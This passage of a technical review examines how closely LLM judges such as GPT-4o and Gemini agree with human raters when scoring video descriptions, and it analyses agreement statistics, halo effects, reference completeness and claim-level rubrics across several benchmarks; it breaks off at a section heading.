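| Relevant individuals | Question | 84.7 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| Social and emotional analysis | General | 86.9 | 85.2 | 92.4 |
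| Topic and context | General | 84.8 | 85.0 | 91.4 |
| Scene description | General | 89.6 | 92.8 | 94.1 |
| Following the prompt | General | 88.8 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Relevant scene details | Question | 86.9 | 92.1 | 90.9 |
| Following the prompt | Question | 86.4 | 92.2 | 91.1 |

Gemini agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on seven of the 12 dimensions, and the gap was largest for answer detail on both tasks. People also found detail hard to score when the description had to answer a question, where their agreement was the lowest of the 12 dimensions.

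InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model, exceeded the human-human F1 on every dimension, but this does not make it a better judge than a person, because F1 favours lenient judges when most answers pass. Suppose two people each pass 80 of 100 descriptions and agree on 68 of those passes. Their F1 is 85%. A judge that passes all 100 descriptions does not distinguish good ones from bad, yet its F1 with either person is 89%.

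InternVL3-78B was lenient. On the general task, it gave the ten models an average of 26.6 out of 30, while people gave them 22.2 and Gemini 23.0. Mathur and colleagues checked that their judges gave low scores to descriptions of the wrong video, but recognising such a description is much easier than deciding whether a description of the right video has enough detail.

Shimomoto and colleagues also found signs that judges and people favor different things, although they do not report agreement by dimension. Their judges received each video or a series of frames from it, then scored commentaries from 1 to 5 for content, helpfulness and engagement. Crowd workers watched the videos with the commentary as subtitles and scored the same three qualities. Some commentaries came from people and others from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how much higher Gemini's commentaries scored on average than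 the human ones.

| Dimension | Crowd workers | GPT-4o as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.22 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Helpfulness | 0.45 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Engagement | 0.44 | 1.30 | 1.70 |

Both judges gave the model's commentaries a much larger lead than crowd workers did, and this difference was largest on engagement and smallest on content. Gemini may have favoured its own writing, but GPT-4o shows the same pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation. The judges also read the commentary as text, while the crowd workers read it in time with the video. A lively sentence may be less engaging when it appears several seconds after the event it describes. The judges' averages appear to cover more videos than the crowd workers' do, but this is unlikely to explain differences of half a point or more.

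The overall coefficients in this study look better for the judges. GPT-4o had a Kendall coefficient of 0.37 with the crowd workers, and Gemini had one of 0.32. Two experts, both co-authors, reached only 0.41 with each other on a smaller sample, so people's own scores for commentaries are inconsistent. The two judges agreed more with each other (0.49) than either did with the crowd. Shimomoto and colleagues put the agreement between the judges at about 0.60, but that figure seems to include each judge's agreement with its own repeated scores.

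When GPT-4o scored the same commentary three times, its scores had a published standard deviation of 0.01 for content and engagement but 1.36 for helpfulness. A deviation of 1.36 means that the three scores for a typical commentary were about as far apart as 2, 3 and 5. If that figure is correct, a single helpfulness score from GPT-4o is very unreliable. The figure needs checking, however, because the scores on the other two dimensions are so stable that it may be a misprint.

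### How one impression can fill every score

A rater who likes an answer may give it high scores on every dimension, even those where it is weak. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it can affect both GPT judges and people. In the invented example below, the human rater scores correctness and detail separately, while the judge bases both scores on the answer's overall quality.

| Answer | Human: correctness | Human: detail | Judge: correctness | Judge: detail |
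|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and full | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accurate but sparse | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Inaccurate but full | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Inaccurate and sparse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge's scores correlate at 0.71 with the human scores on each dimension, which would count as strong in many studies. For the average of the two dimensions, the correlation is 1.00. Yet the judge's scores don't distinguish an accurate but sparse answer from an inaccurate but full one, which is what separate scores are supposed to do.

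Researchers can detect the problem by comparing scores across dimensions. In the example, the judge's detail scores have a correlation of 0.71 with human scores for both detail and correctness. If the judge measured detail specifically, the correlation would be clearly higher for detail than for correctness. None of the six studies reports these comparisons.

The results of An and colleagues fit this pattern, because their overall correlation of 0.77 is higher than the correlation on any single dimension. They attribute this to averaging, which does cancel out some of the random error. But an overall impression shared between dimensions would also make the overall correlation higher, so the 0.77 is not evidence that the judge separates the five dimensions well. If the human raters also scored by overall impression, even the single-dimension correlations would be too high.

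The Video-ChatGPT protocol uses a separate prompt to score each dimension, so the judge can't copy a score it has just given. Shimomoto and colleagues instead ask for all three scores at once. Even with separate prompts, a fluent style or an obvious mistake could affect every score, because the judge is given the same answer each time.

A more direct test is to change one thing in an answer and see which scores move. An and colleagues took real trajectories and removed everything that supported one required piece of evidence. The overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.41 on average, and in 73% of cases the judge also lowered its rating for that piece of evidence. But the study does not report how each of the five dimension scores moved. Coverage should fall, and grounding and completeness might too. Task understanding should stay about the same if the rest of the trajectory still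 shows that the system understood the question, so a large fall in that score would suggest a halo effect.

### Ten clinicians and a correlation of 0.977

Su and colleagues report a correlation of 0.977, by far the highest of the six studies, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.817. Ten board-certified clinicians scored 30 samples on the same five dimensions as GPT-4.1: medical terminology, identification of instruments and anatomy, level of specificity, understanding of the procedure, and accuracy of actions and states.

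The study does not explain what a single data point in this correlation is. It could be one clinician's score for one caption on one dimension, or an average over the ten clinicians, the five dimensions, or several captions. A figure caption refers to average ratings by the clinicians, so some averaging is likely. Kappa needs separate categories, so it must come from different data or from rounded averages. The study also does not state whether the kappa is weighted.

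Averaging over ten clinicians would raise the correlation considerably, but it would not produce 0.977 from poor agreement. If any two clinicians' scores have a correlation of ρ and their errors are independent, the highest correlation a judge can expect with the average of ten is:

r_max = √(10ρ / (1 + 9ρ))

If the clinicians correlate with each other at ρ = 0.5, a judge's correlation with their average cannot exceed 0.95. Even a judge with no random error could reach 0.977 only if the clinicians correlated at about 0.68 or more. If they correlate at 0.80, a correlation of 0.977 with their average implies one of about 0.88 with a single clinician. That would still be excellent, and it is a more realistic guide to how well GPT-4.1 matches one expert.

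Averaging over the five dimensions or over several captions could raise the figure further, so agreement on single scores could be much lower. The choice of samples matters too. On the full benchmark, GPT-4.1 as judge gave average scores of about 2.1 to 2.5 to its own captions and up to 4.2 to captions from one of the models that Su and colleagues trained. A mix of such captions would be easy to rank, but Su and colleagues do not say which models wrote the 30 samples.

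Su and colleagues conclude from a separate chart of correlations by dimension that the judge agrees very closely with clinicians on all five dimensions. The same question about averaging applies to these correlations as to the overall figure, so they can't show that GPT-4.1 scores one dimension of a single caption as reliably as a clinician.

### What this means for the Video-ChatGPT dimensions

None of the six studies compares GPT-3.5 with human raters on the five dimensions of the Video-ChatGPT protocol, and Maaz and colleagues did not make that comparison either. Su and colleagues cite the protocol in connection with their scoring scale but use different dimensions and a newer judge.

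At least two papers report results on dimensions similar to detail orientation. GPT-4o's coefficient for completeness in *G-VEval* was between 0.50 and 0.58, depending on its input, and Gemini's largest shortfall in *SOCIAL CAPTION* was on answer detail. Both results are reasons for caution about small differences in detail scores, such as the 0.02-point gap between Video-ChatGPT and Video Chat. They do not show how accurate GPT-3.5's scores were, because both papers used newer judges to score different kinds of text.

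None of these studies has a dimension close to temporal understanding. Tong and colleagues include scene transitions under completeness, but their clips last less than ten seconds and GPT-4o received at most three frames. Some questions in *AgentVidBench* depend on the order of events, but no dimension scores whether an answer gets that order right.

A test similar to the removal test could check this dimension. Researchers could take answers that describe events in the right order, swap two events, and have both the judge and people who have watched the video score the two versions. The temporal understanding score should fall, but the detail orientation score should stay the same because the answer still mentions the same events. If the judge lowers both scores and people lower only the first, the judge's detail score partly measures something other than detail.

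## Why does agreement on short answers say little about long descriptions?

Agreement of 91% to 98% on short answers shows that a judge can compare one fact with a reference. A long description contains many facts, some of which the reference may not mention, and the judge also has to decide how much each error or omission matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) checked the automatic scoring in *TempCompass*, a benchmark about motion and change in videos, on both kinds of answer. It agreed with people who had watched the videos on at least 98% of answers to fixed-choice questions, but on only 79% of captions.

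### How long the reference answers are

Most video question-answering datasets have very short reference answers. The table combines word counts from Fang and colleagues with those from *LF-VIDEOQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026), a set of 6,327 questions about what film characters know and believe.

| Dataset | Average reference answer, in words | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 1.0 | Fang and colleagues |
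| MSRVTT-QA | 1.0 | Fang and colleagues |
| TGIF-QA | 1.5 | Fang and colleagues |
| ActivityNet-QA | 1.3 or 1.9 | Fang and colleagues; Shaar and colleagues |
| MovieChat-1K | 2.3 | Shaar and colleagues |
| NExT-QA | 2.6 | Shaar and colleagues |
| MMBench-Video | 8.4 | Fang and colleagues |
| LF-VideoQA | 61 | Shaar and colleagues |

Fang and colleagues asked the volunteers who wrote MMBench-Video for detailed answers. The answer lengths have a standard deviation of 7.7 words, almost as large as the average, so many are probably still only a few words long.

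The 61-word answers in LF-VideoQA contain about four claims each. One question is how Wolverine's trust in Deadpool has changed since Deadpool recruited him. A full answer has to connect a promise at minute 35 of the film, an admission at minute 61 and a refusal at minute 112.

With a one-word reference, a text-only judge can confirm only one fact, however long the scored answer is.

### A description with 12 claims

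Suppose a model describes the video of the dog and the scooter in 12 claims. Four are in the reference, such as the dog walking along the sidewalk. Six are true but absent from the reference, such as the child's red helmet. The other two, that the dog wears a blue collar and that the child rings a bell, are false.

| Claims | Number | Text-only judge | Rater who watches the video |
|---|---|---|---|
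| True and in the reference | 4 | Can confirm them | Can confirm them |
| True but not in the reference | 6 | Cannot tell them from false ones | Can confirm them |
| False, but the reference does not rule them out | 2 | Cannot tell them from true ones | Can reject them |

Ten of the 12 claims (83%) are true. A judge that accepts every claim the reference does not contradict would score the description at 100%, while one that accepts only claims the reference contains would score it at 33%. Each judge would give the same score no matter how many of the eight claims missing from the reference were true.

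The judge could assess details by how plausible they are, but a blue collar is as plausible as a red helmet, so this wouldn't show whether either is in the video. Raters who read only the text have the same problem.

Results on video captions suggest that a single reference leaves out things that people give credit for. VATEX-Eval, the caption benchmark that Waheed and colleagues used, has several references for each clip. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) reports results for G-VEval, the GPT-4o method from Tong and colleagues, whose Kendall coefficient with the human ratings was 0.45 when it used one reference and 0.48 when it used nine. The coefficients of four other automatic scorers rose by between 0.05 and 0.08. Additional references supply alternative wordings as well as new details, so missing details may explain only part of the improvement.

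### How errors add up

Even with a complete reference, a judge has more chances to make a mistake on a long description. If it is right on 95% of single claims and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 12 right is:

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

Agreement on short answers ranges from 91% to 98%. At those two rates, the judge's chance of getting a description entirely right is 32% and 78%. If its errors cluster in a few difficult descriptions, it will get more descriptions entirely right. In the extreme case, where it gets either every claim in a description right or every claim wrong, it would still be right about 95% of descriptions.

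How much this matters depends on how researchers use the verdicts. If they calculate the share of true claims in a 12-claim description, one mistake changes the result by only about eight percentage points, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The effect is much larger if they count a description as free of hallucination only when every claim passes. A judge that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims would then find at least one fault in 46% of accurate 12-claim descriptions.

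### Captions that test a single point

TempCompass has three tasks in which the model chooses an answer: multiple choice, yes or no, and picking the caption that fits the video. In a fourth task, the model receives several pieces of information and must write a caption based on the only correct one.

GPT-3.5 scores each of these captions by using it to answer a multiple-choice question, without seeing the video. The choices include an option that none of the others is correct, and the caption passes if GPT-3.5 chooses the right answer. For example, one question asks whether a person drops, pushes, rotates or picks up a pineapple. A caption saying that a smiling chef picks up a pineapple in a busy kitchen would pass if the person does pick it up, even if there is no chef and no kitchen.

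To check the scoring, three of the authors watched the videos and marked 100 responses per task as correct or incorrect. The responses came from SPHINX-v2 and Video-LLaVA. The raters were told to reject any caption with content inconsistent with the video. On the first three tasks, GPT-3.5 handled only the responses in which hand-written rules found no clear choice. The last column of the table gives GPT-3.5's estimated share, based on the published success rates of those rules and assuming that SPHINX-v2 and Video-LLaVA each supplied half of the responses.

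| Task | Agreement with the raters | Share of responses that GPT-3.5 scored |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 99.67% | About 31% |
| Yes or no | 98.33% | Almost none |
| Choosing a caption | 99.0% | About 17% |
| Writing a caption | 79.33% | All |

Agreement on yes-or-no questions therefore shows almost nothing about GPT-3.5 as a judge. Captions do test its judgment, and Liu and colleagues attribute its disagreements with human raters to invented content that a text-only judge has difficulty detecting.

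Another result supports this explanation. The same scoring method passed about 97% of the captions that people wrote for 50 of the items, so it seldom rejects a good caption. Most of the disagreements therefore probably involve captions that GPT-3.5 passed and the raters rejected.

GPT-3.5 passed roughly 35% of the two models' captions in the full benchmark. If the 100 captions in the check were typical, it passed about 35 of them. If every disagreement was over a caption that GPT-3.5 passed and the rater rejected, the average rater rejected about 21 of those 35 and passed only about 14 of the 100. Rejecting every caption would then have agreed with the raters about 86% of the time, more often than GPT-3.5 did.

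These captions were not long, since half of the instructions asked for a brief one. A longer description would give the model more room to add details irrelevant to the multiple-choice question.

### Why Dr.V's captions are easier to judge

*Dr.V* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hallucination in video models, reports much higher agreement for GPT-4o's verdicts on 200 caption-generation items, at 98.5% with a kappa of 0.96. This looks like evidence that a GPT judge can score descriptive answers as reliably as short ones.

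The task closely resembles the one in TempCompass. The model receives four structured options and writes a caption from the one that matches the video. In the published example, all four options contain a person and a red car and differ only in the verb (drive, show, clean or close). Each item also targets one of 14 types of hallucination, such as a wrong colour or a wrong action. GPT-4o therefore mainly has to judge one point per caption, much as it would for a short answer.

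According to Luo and colleagues, the caption must also reflect the content of the video, a broader requirement. The meaning of the 98.5% depends on whether the raters enforced it. If they checked only the choice of option, the figure is in line with the results for short answers. If they rejected every caption with an invented detail, as the raters for TempCompass did, it would be much stronger evidence that the judge is reliable.

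The sample may also have been easier to judge. If the judge and the raters passed similar shares of the captions, agreement of 98.5% and a kappa of 0.96 imply that they passed roughly three quarters. In the full benchmark, only the strongest models have pass rates near that, at 69% to 74%. Their captions probably contain fewer invented details for a judge to miss than the captions in TempCompass.

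In the published example, a judge and a rater could also agree on a questionable verdict. The original caption describes a person showing a red car's performance on a mountain road, so the correct verb is apparently "show". But that person is probably driving the car, so a caption based on "drive" could also be true of the video. Both the judge and a rater who followed the answer key would reject it.

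Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their format makes captions easier to score but gives up a direct test of free-form writing.

### Weighing errors against omissions

A single score for a description has to account for both errors and omissions. The 12-claim description of the dog video makes two false claims. A shorter description with only the four claims in the reference would make none, but it would omit six true details. A rater who cares most about accuracy would prefer the shorter description, and one who cares most about completeness would prefer the longer one. Raters rarely face this choice with a short answer, because it is incorrect whether it omits the one fact or gets it wrong.

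Two raters who notice exactly the same faults can therefore give very different scores. Suppose one rater counts errors three times as heavily as omissions, and the other does the opposite. If errors and omissions vary equally across descriptions and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the two raters' scores is:

r = (6 + 10ρ) / (10 + 6ρ)

When errors and omissions are unrelated, the correlation between the two raters' scores (r) is 0.60. But longer descriptions may leave out less and invent more, which would make the correlation between errors and omissions (ρ) negative. At ρ = −0.5, r falls to 0.14, and no judge could agree closely with both raters.

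No study here reports how raters weighed the two kinds of fault, but two report limited agreement between humans on descriptive text. For Vid-Lepus, a dataset of video captions, Koyama and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate captions on a five-point scale, considering descriptiveness, relevance and fluency. The workers gave 14,802 ratings to 5,637 captions, an average of 2.6 per caption. Scoring each dimension separately would have required at least three ratings per caption, so the raters evidently gave one overall score.

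The crowd workers in Vid-Lepus reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, slightly higher than the 0.37 and 0.44 in two comparable datasets of image captions. The two people who graded short answers about surgical videos reached a kappa of 0.78, though the statistics and rating scales differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. An expert also resolved the largest disagreements in Vid-Lepus. If alpha includes those corrections, the crowd workers' own agreement was lower.

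In LF-VideoQA, two people checked reference answers generated by a language model. They agreed in 80.6% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the criterion, but Shaar and colleagues caution that agreement beyond chance was limited.

Their check also suggests that people overlook or forgive some faults when they judge a long answer as a whole. Both annotators wanted to keep 85.3% of the 150 reference answers, but both considered only 80.4% of the 494 claims factually supported. That leaves about 97 claims that at least one annotator did not accept, but only 22 answers that at least one would not keep. To contain all 97 claims, those 22 answers would need to average more than four of them each, but the 150 answers averaged only 3.3 claims in total. The annotators therefore almost certainly kept some answers containing a claim that at least one of them had not accepted.

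### From short to long image captions

The most direct comparison of short and long descriptions uses images. *VELA* (Matsuda, Wada and colleagues, 2025) introduces LongCap-Arena, a benchmark of image captions that average over 100 words. Ten models wrote the captions, and people who saw the images rated each caption for descriptiveness (how much detail it covers), relevance (errors in objects, attributes and relationships) and fluency (the quality of the language).

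Matsuda and colleagues tested several automatic scorers that had done well on short captions. The table compares the scorers' results for long captions, from LongCap-Arena's two test sets, with those Koyama and colleagues list for Flickr8K-Expert, an older set of short image captions. All figures are Kendall's τ_c, a rank correlation coefficient that allows for ties and short scales.

| Scorer | Short captions | Long captions, descriptiveness | Long captions, relevance |
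|---|---|---|---|
| Polos | 0.56 | 0.29 and 0.41 | 0.18 and 0.22 |
| FLEUR | 0.53 | 0.17 and 0.13 | 0.03 and 0.11 |
| G-VEval | 0.59 with references, 0.60 without | 0.28 and 0.38 | 0.23 and 0.22 |

All three scorers agree with people much less on long captions. Polos is limited by its reliance on CLIP, an image-text model that can read at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), too few for a typical caption in the new benchmark. FLEUR and G-VEval use large language models that can read the whole text, but their coefficients also fall sharply.

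Length may not explain the whole drop. The two benchmarks contain different images and captions, and a set with more obvious mistakes would be easier to rank. Agreement may also have fallen because the scorers give one overall score, which the table compares with human scores for separate dimensions.

Matsuda and colleagues showed that the choice of prompt matters. G-VEval runs on GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did considerably better than G-VEval on descriptiveness when they asked it directly about the three dimensions. They also had six new people rate the long captions, three for each test set, and compared each person's scores with the benchmark's human ratings.

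| Evaluator | Descriptiveness | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 0.56 and 0.49 | 0.47 and 0.53 | 0.25 and 0.24 |
| GPT-4o with the image only | 0.54 and 0.44 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.21 and 0.25 |
| GPT-4o with the image and references | 0.47 and 0.47 | 0.26 and 0.30 | 0.35 and 0.25 |
| VELA | 0.56 and 0.54 | 0.40 and 0.52 | 0.57 and 0.39 |

GPT-4o comes close to a person on descriptiveness but is clearly worse on relevance, the dimension about factual errors. The size of the relevance gap on the first test set is slightly uncertain because the human figure appears in the paper's text as 0.41 instead of 0.47. The 0.47 figure is probably right, since it matches the gap between people and VELA reported elsewhere in the text.

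References did not help GPT-4o find errors. Its coefficients for relevance were lower with references on both test sets, although its results also varied between runs. This is possibly because GPT-4o marked down true details that the references did not mention, but the experiment did not test this.

Matsuda and colleagues developed VELA, a scorer with one model that compares the caption with the references and another that compares it with the image. VELA beats GPT-4o on every dimension in both test sets, and they describe its performance as superhuman. But they trained it on ratings from the same benchmark, so it could learn how that group of raters tends to score, while the six new people had no such training. Even so, VELA did slightly worse than a person on relevance in both test sets.

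### Do length and fluency sway the judge?

A judge may also give a high score to a description because it is long or well written. GPT-4o did so for some of the captions that Matsuda and colleagues print. One caption repeated that a stadium was used for football matches. People gave it 0.5 out of 1 for fluency, while GPT-4o gave it 1.0. Another caption invented a bench and two parked cars. People gave it 0.47 for relevance, while GPT-4o gave it 0.9. Matsuda and colleagues use these captions to illustrate where VELA does better, so they do not show how often GPT-4o makes such mistakes.

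A judge's response to fluency is also hard to measure when people hardly agree about fluency themselves. An individual's fluency scores agreed only weakly with the benchmark's ratings, with a coefficient of about 0.25. GPT-4o's coefficients were similar or slightly higher, so we can conclude little from them about how well it recognises good writing.

BLEU's results suggest indirectly that length could raise agreement on descriptiveness. BLEU, an older measure that counts the word sequences a caption shares with its references, had coefficients of 0.29 and 0.32 with human ratings of descriptiveness, matching G-VEval on the first test set. BLEU doesn't check facts, and its coefficients for relevance were only 0.02 and −0.10. Longer captions tend to share more phrases with a long reference and to cover more details, so a judge that rewarded length might agree with people to some extent on descriptiveness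 without checking any details.

None of these studies changed the length or style of a description while keeping its facts the same. Researchers could do this for video by taking a description that people have already checked and adding repetition or rewriting it in smoother prose. They would then ask the judge and people who had watched the video to score each version. If only the judge's score for correctness rose, the change in length or style would be the likely cause.

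### Paragraphs about videos

Longer text does not lower agreement on every test. Koyama and colleagues list results for paragraphs, sentences and words on ActivityNet-Fact and YouCook2-Fact, two benchmarks of factual consistency in video captions. In 17 of 20 comparisons, a scorer's correlation with people was higher for paragraphs than for sentences. With references, G-VEval's Pearson correlation was 0.57 for paragraphs and 0.48 for sentences on ActivityNet-Fact, and 0.72 and 0.67 on YouCook2-Fact.

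Koyama and colleagues' scorer, Rigel, shows the same pattern. They replaced the part of a language model that chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens with a small component that chooses among five scores. They first trained this component to reproduce the model's own scores, then adjusted the model to match human ratings from Vid-Lepus and a set of image captions. With references, Rigel's correlation with human ratings of paragraphs was higher than G-VEval's on ActivityNet-Fact, at 0.68, but lower than G-VEval's on YouCook2-Fact, at 0.65.

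These results show that some scorers can rank paragraphs about videos by factual consistency fairly well. But raters judging factual consistency don't have to weigh errors against omissions, which is one of the main difficulties with long descriptions. A scorer's mistakes on single sentences can also cancel out over a paragraph, so it can rank paragraphs reasonably well and still be unreliable at identifying which sentence is false.

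## Does checking a long answer claim by claim bring the judge closer to people?

Judges agree with people fairly well when they only have to decide whether a description mentions a particular event. In a 2026 test on video captions, three judges made the same decision as people on 84% to 97% of events, depending on the judge and the kind of event. But this check only finds what a description leaves out. The judge must also decide whether everything else in the description is true, and an incomplete reference makes that just as hard for single claims as for whole answers.

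Claim-level scoring splits an answer or a reference into single claims, and the judge scores each one separately. This is much like scoring a short answer, and the judge doesn't have to weigh errors against omissions in a single number.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

Shaar and colleagues check answers claim by claim in LF-VideoQA, their set of questions about what film characters know and believe. Each question has a rubric, a list of claims that an OpenAI model drafted and then checked against the screenplay. On average, a rubric has 2.4 core claims, which a complete answer must make, and 1.4 context claims, which the answer may omit but must not contradict. Another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, receives only the rubric and the answer, and judges whether each claim is asserted, contradicted or omitted.

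The scores for one answer are:

Recall = core claims asserted / all core claims

Precision = rubric claims asserted / (rubric claims asserted + rubric claims contradicted)

Contradiction rate = rubric claims contradicted / all rubric claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One question asks how Gordon's relationship with László in *The Brutalist* has changed by the time of a scene on a construction site. Suppose a model gives this invented answer, to be graded with the question's actual rubric: "Gordon and László now work together. Gordon has become the foreman and remains completely loyal. When László mistreats a young employee, Gordon objects."

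| Rubric claim | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon and László become working partners | Context | Asserted |
| Gordon's loyalty to László reaches its limit | Context | Contradicted |
| Gordon challenges László's treatment of the young employee | Core | Asserted |
| László orders Gordon off the construction site | Core | Omitted |

The answer asserts one of the two core claims, so recall is 0.50. It asserts two rubric claims and contradicts one, so precision is 0.67. The contradiction rate is 0.25 and F1 is 0.57.

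Some claims still need interpretation. Shaar and colleagues print two real answers to this question that both say László threatens to dismiss Gordon. The judge gave one of them credit for the claim that László orders Gordon off the site, apparently because that answer also quotes him shouting "You go!", but gave the other no credit. Two people could easily disagree about whether a threat with that quotation amounts to an order.

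### What this precision leaves out

The statement that Gordon has become the foreman comes from another real answer, and Shaar and colleagues identify it as an invention. It doesn't affect the scores above, because the rubric doesn't cover Gordon's job and the judge's instructions exclude anything outside the rubric. The answer could contain ten more such inventions and still have a precision of 0.67. This precision therefore measures only hallucinations that conflict with something on the list.

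The published precision figures are also low for a reason unrelated to false statements. The table gives results for two models that received the full screenplay.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.509 | 0.703 | 0.103 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.072 | 0.120 | 0.016 |

InternVL3.5 asserted about 7% of the core claims and contradicted under 2% of all rubric claims, so when it took a position on a claim, it was right roughly four times out of five, about as often as Qwen3.8. Its precision could be 0.12 only if most of its answers neither asserted nor contradicted anything in the rubric and the calculation counted their precision as zero, though the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. The large gap in precision between the two models therefore mostly reflects how often their answers addressed the rubric.

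### Agreement among three judges

To test whether the verdicts depend on the judge, Shaar and colleagues had three models grade the same answers to 200 questions. Each judge gave 27,875 verdicts on about 845 different claims, which recur across 33 sets of answers. Agreement was highest between the two OpenAI models, gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. Kappa was 0.73 between Gemini 3.8 Flash and gpt-5.6-luna, and 0.71 between Gemini 3.8 Flash and gpt-5.6-terra.

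Most verdicts were probably "omitted", since recall was low for nearly every model. In the main results, the average answer asserted about 13% of claims and contradicted about 9%. If the test sample was similar, the kappas correspond to raw agreement of roughly 90%. However, precision depends on the claims that an answer asserts or contradicts, and when one judge gave either of those verdicts, another judge would have given the same one at most about four times in five.

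This agreement is between models, so it doesn't show whether people would give the same verdicts. The three judges could all be too strict about paraphrases, or all accept an answer that only hints at a claim. Shaar and colleagues' question selection also removed some difficult cases. They had the judge grade every reference answer against its own rubric, and dropped the question if the judge found that a core claim was missing. Model answers are likely to express the same claims less predictably.

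In the human study by Shaar and colleagues, two annotators checked the dataset. Both wanted to keep 83.3% of the 150 questions, and both considered 75.5% of the 494 claims adequately supported by the scenes cited as evidence, but their agreement beyond chance was limited. Neither this study nor the test of three judges compared the judge's verdicts on model answers with human verdicts.

Such a comparison would be fairly easy, because a rater would need only the rubric and the answer, not a two-hour film. It wouldn't reveal errors in the rubric, though, because a rater who follows the rubric would repeat them.

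### Checking captions event by event

*AVSCap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared claim-level verdicts with human ones. Its benchmark has 1,226 clips of 30 to 120 seconds, with captions written by people. GPT-5 splits each reference caption into visual events, audio events, and combined events that link a sound to what is on screen, such as a marker squeaking as a hand draws on a whiteboard. A text-only judge then decides whether a model's caption covers each event, and the score is the share of events covered.

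The researchers compared three judges' decisions with human decisions on 200 videos. The table shows the percentage of events on which each judge agreed with the humans.

| Judge | Visual events | Audio events | Combined events | All events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 95 | 91 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 89 | 87 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92 | 88 | 84 | 88 |

None of the judges is a GPT model, but the results are useful evidence about the method. Gemini's figures for visual and audio events are within the range for short answers. All three judges did worst on combined events, where a caption must mention the sight and the sound and connect them.

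Wang and colleagues report percent agreement without kappa, and do not say which models wrote the captions. These omissions matter most for combined events, because weak models miss nearly all of them. The next table shows what 91% agreement would mean for captions from four of the models they tested. It uses each model's published recall and assumes that people and the judge accept the same share of events.

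| Source of the captions | Combined events recalled | Agreement from a judge that rejects every event | Kappa at 91% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Hunyuan-Video | 4.5% | 95% | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0% | 93% | 0.31 |
| AVoCaDO | 29.1% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.9% | 51% | 0.82 |

The 91% would be a strong result if the captions came from Gemini 3 Pro, but if they came from ARC-Hunyuan-Video, a judge that rejected everything would do better. Wang and colleagues also do not report how many people made the human decisions, how often they agreed with each other, or whether they had seen the judges' verdicts.

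### Whether the ranking survives a change of judge

Wang and colleagues also compared how the three judges rank models. They chose three models with similar scores, and every judge put them in the same order.

| Judge | ARC-Hunyuan-Video | HumanOmniV2 | MiniCPM-o 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.02 | 14.50 | 14.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.57 | 13.92 | 13.53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 15.63 | 15.13 | 14.78 |

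The order held even for models less than a point apart, which is encouraging. But the scores depend on the judge. Qwen3.5 gave the last-ranked model a higher score than DeepSeek gave the top-ranked one. The check covers only three of the weakest models, and the published results include no human ranking of them.

The most important comparison in *AVSCap* is between much stronger models. AVSCap-7B, which Wang and colleagues trained, scored 60.44 overall, close to 60.54 for Gemini 3 Flash and 60.97 for Gemini 3 Pro. On combined events, it scored 57.7%, compared with 48.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of AVSCap-7B's training rewarded captions in which GPT-5 recognised more of these events, which is very close to what the benchmark measures.

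The judge's instructions may also favour AVSCap-7B's style. The model puts labels for speech, music and sound effects in parentheses next to the actions they accompany. Under the instructions, a label directly after an action counts as linking the sound to the action, whereas a caption in ordinary prose needs a phrase such as "with a loud crash". Figures for agreement between the judge and people on each model's captions would show whether people give labels the same credit.

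A recall score also doesn't separately penalize invented details. In one published example, the reference quotes lyrics from "Call Me Maybe", but AVSCap-7B's caption quotes entirely different words. The caption may fail to match the event about the song, but the invented lyrics don't lower its score any further.

### What counts as one claim

Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors before the judge makes any decision. In the whiteboard example, the hand draws a group of stick figures and another figure facing them, but both drawings are listed as one event. A caption that mentions only the group is half right, but the judge has to accept or reject the whole event.

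Another event in the same list is that the guitar music establishes "an energetic atmosphere". The reference caption describes the music as upbeat but does not mention an atmosphere. A judge that applies the event strictly would reject a caption that describes the music correctly. A human rater with the same list might too, so people would have to check the lists against the captions and videos to find such errors.

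### Precision against an incomplete reference

*Tarsier* (2024) introduced the AutoDQ scoring method together with DREAM-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 varied video clips. AutoDQ defines recall as the share of events in the reference that the model's description supports, and precision as the share of events in the description that the reference supports. *Tarsier2* (2025) gives the definition of recall for both measures, apparently by mistake.

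Unlike precision in LF-VideoQA, AutoDQ's precision covers every event in the description. Invented events lower the score, as do true events that the reference omits. The Tarsier-34B model had a precision of 41.4% and a recall of 32.4%. Some of the other 58.6% of the events it described may be true but missing from the reference, so they are not necessarily all hallucinations.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) found such gaps in DREAM-1K's references. The references often leave out visible camera motion and rarely describe people's appearance or the setting fully. They also contain errors, such as calling multicoloured hair green. A model that describes these details correctly can therefore get a lower precision score.

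The two kinds of precision correspond to the two text-only judges in the example of the 12-claim dog video description. The description would score 100% under LF-VideoQA's definition and 33% under AutoDQ's, although 83% of its claims are true.

### When people check each line against the video

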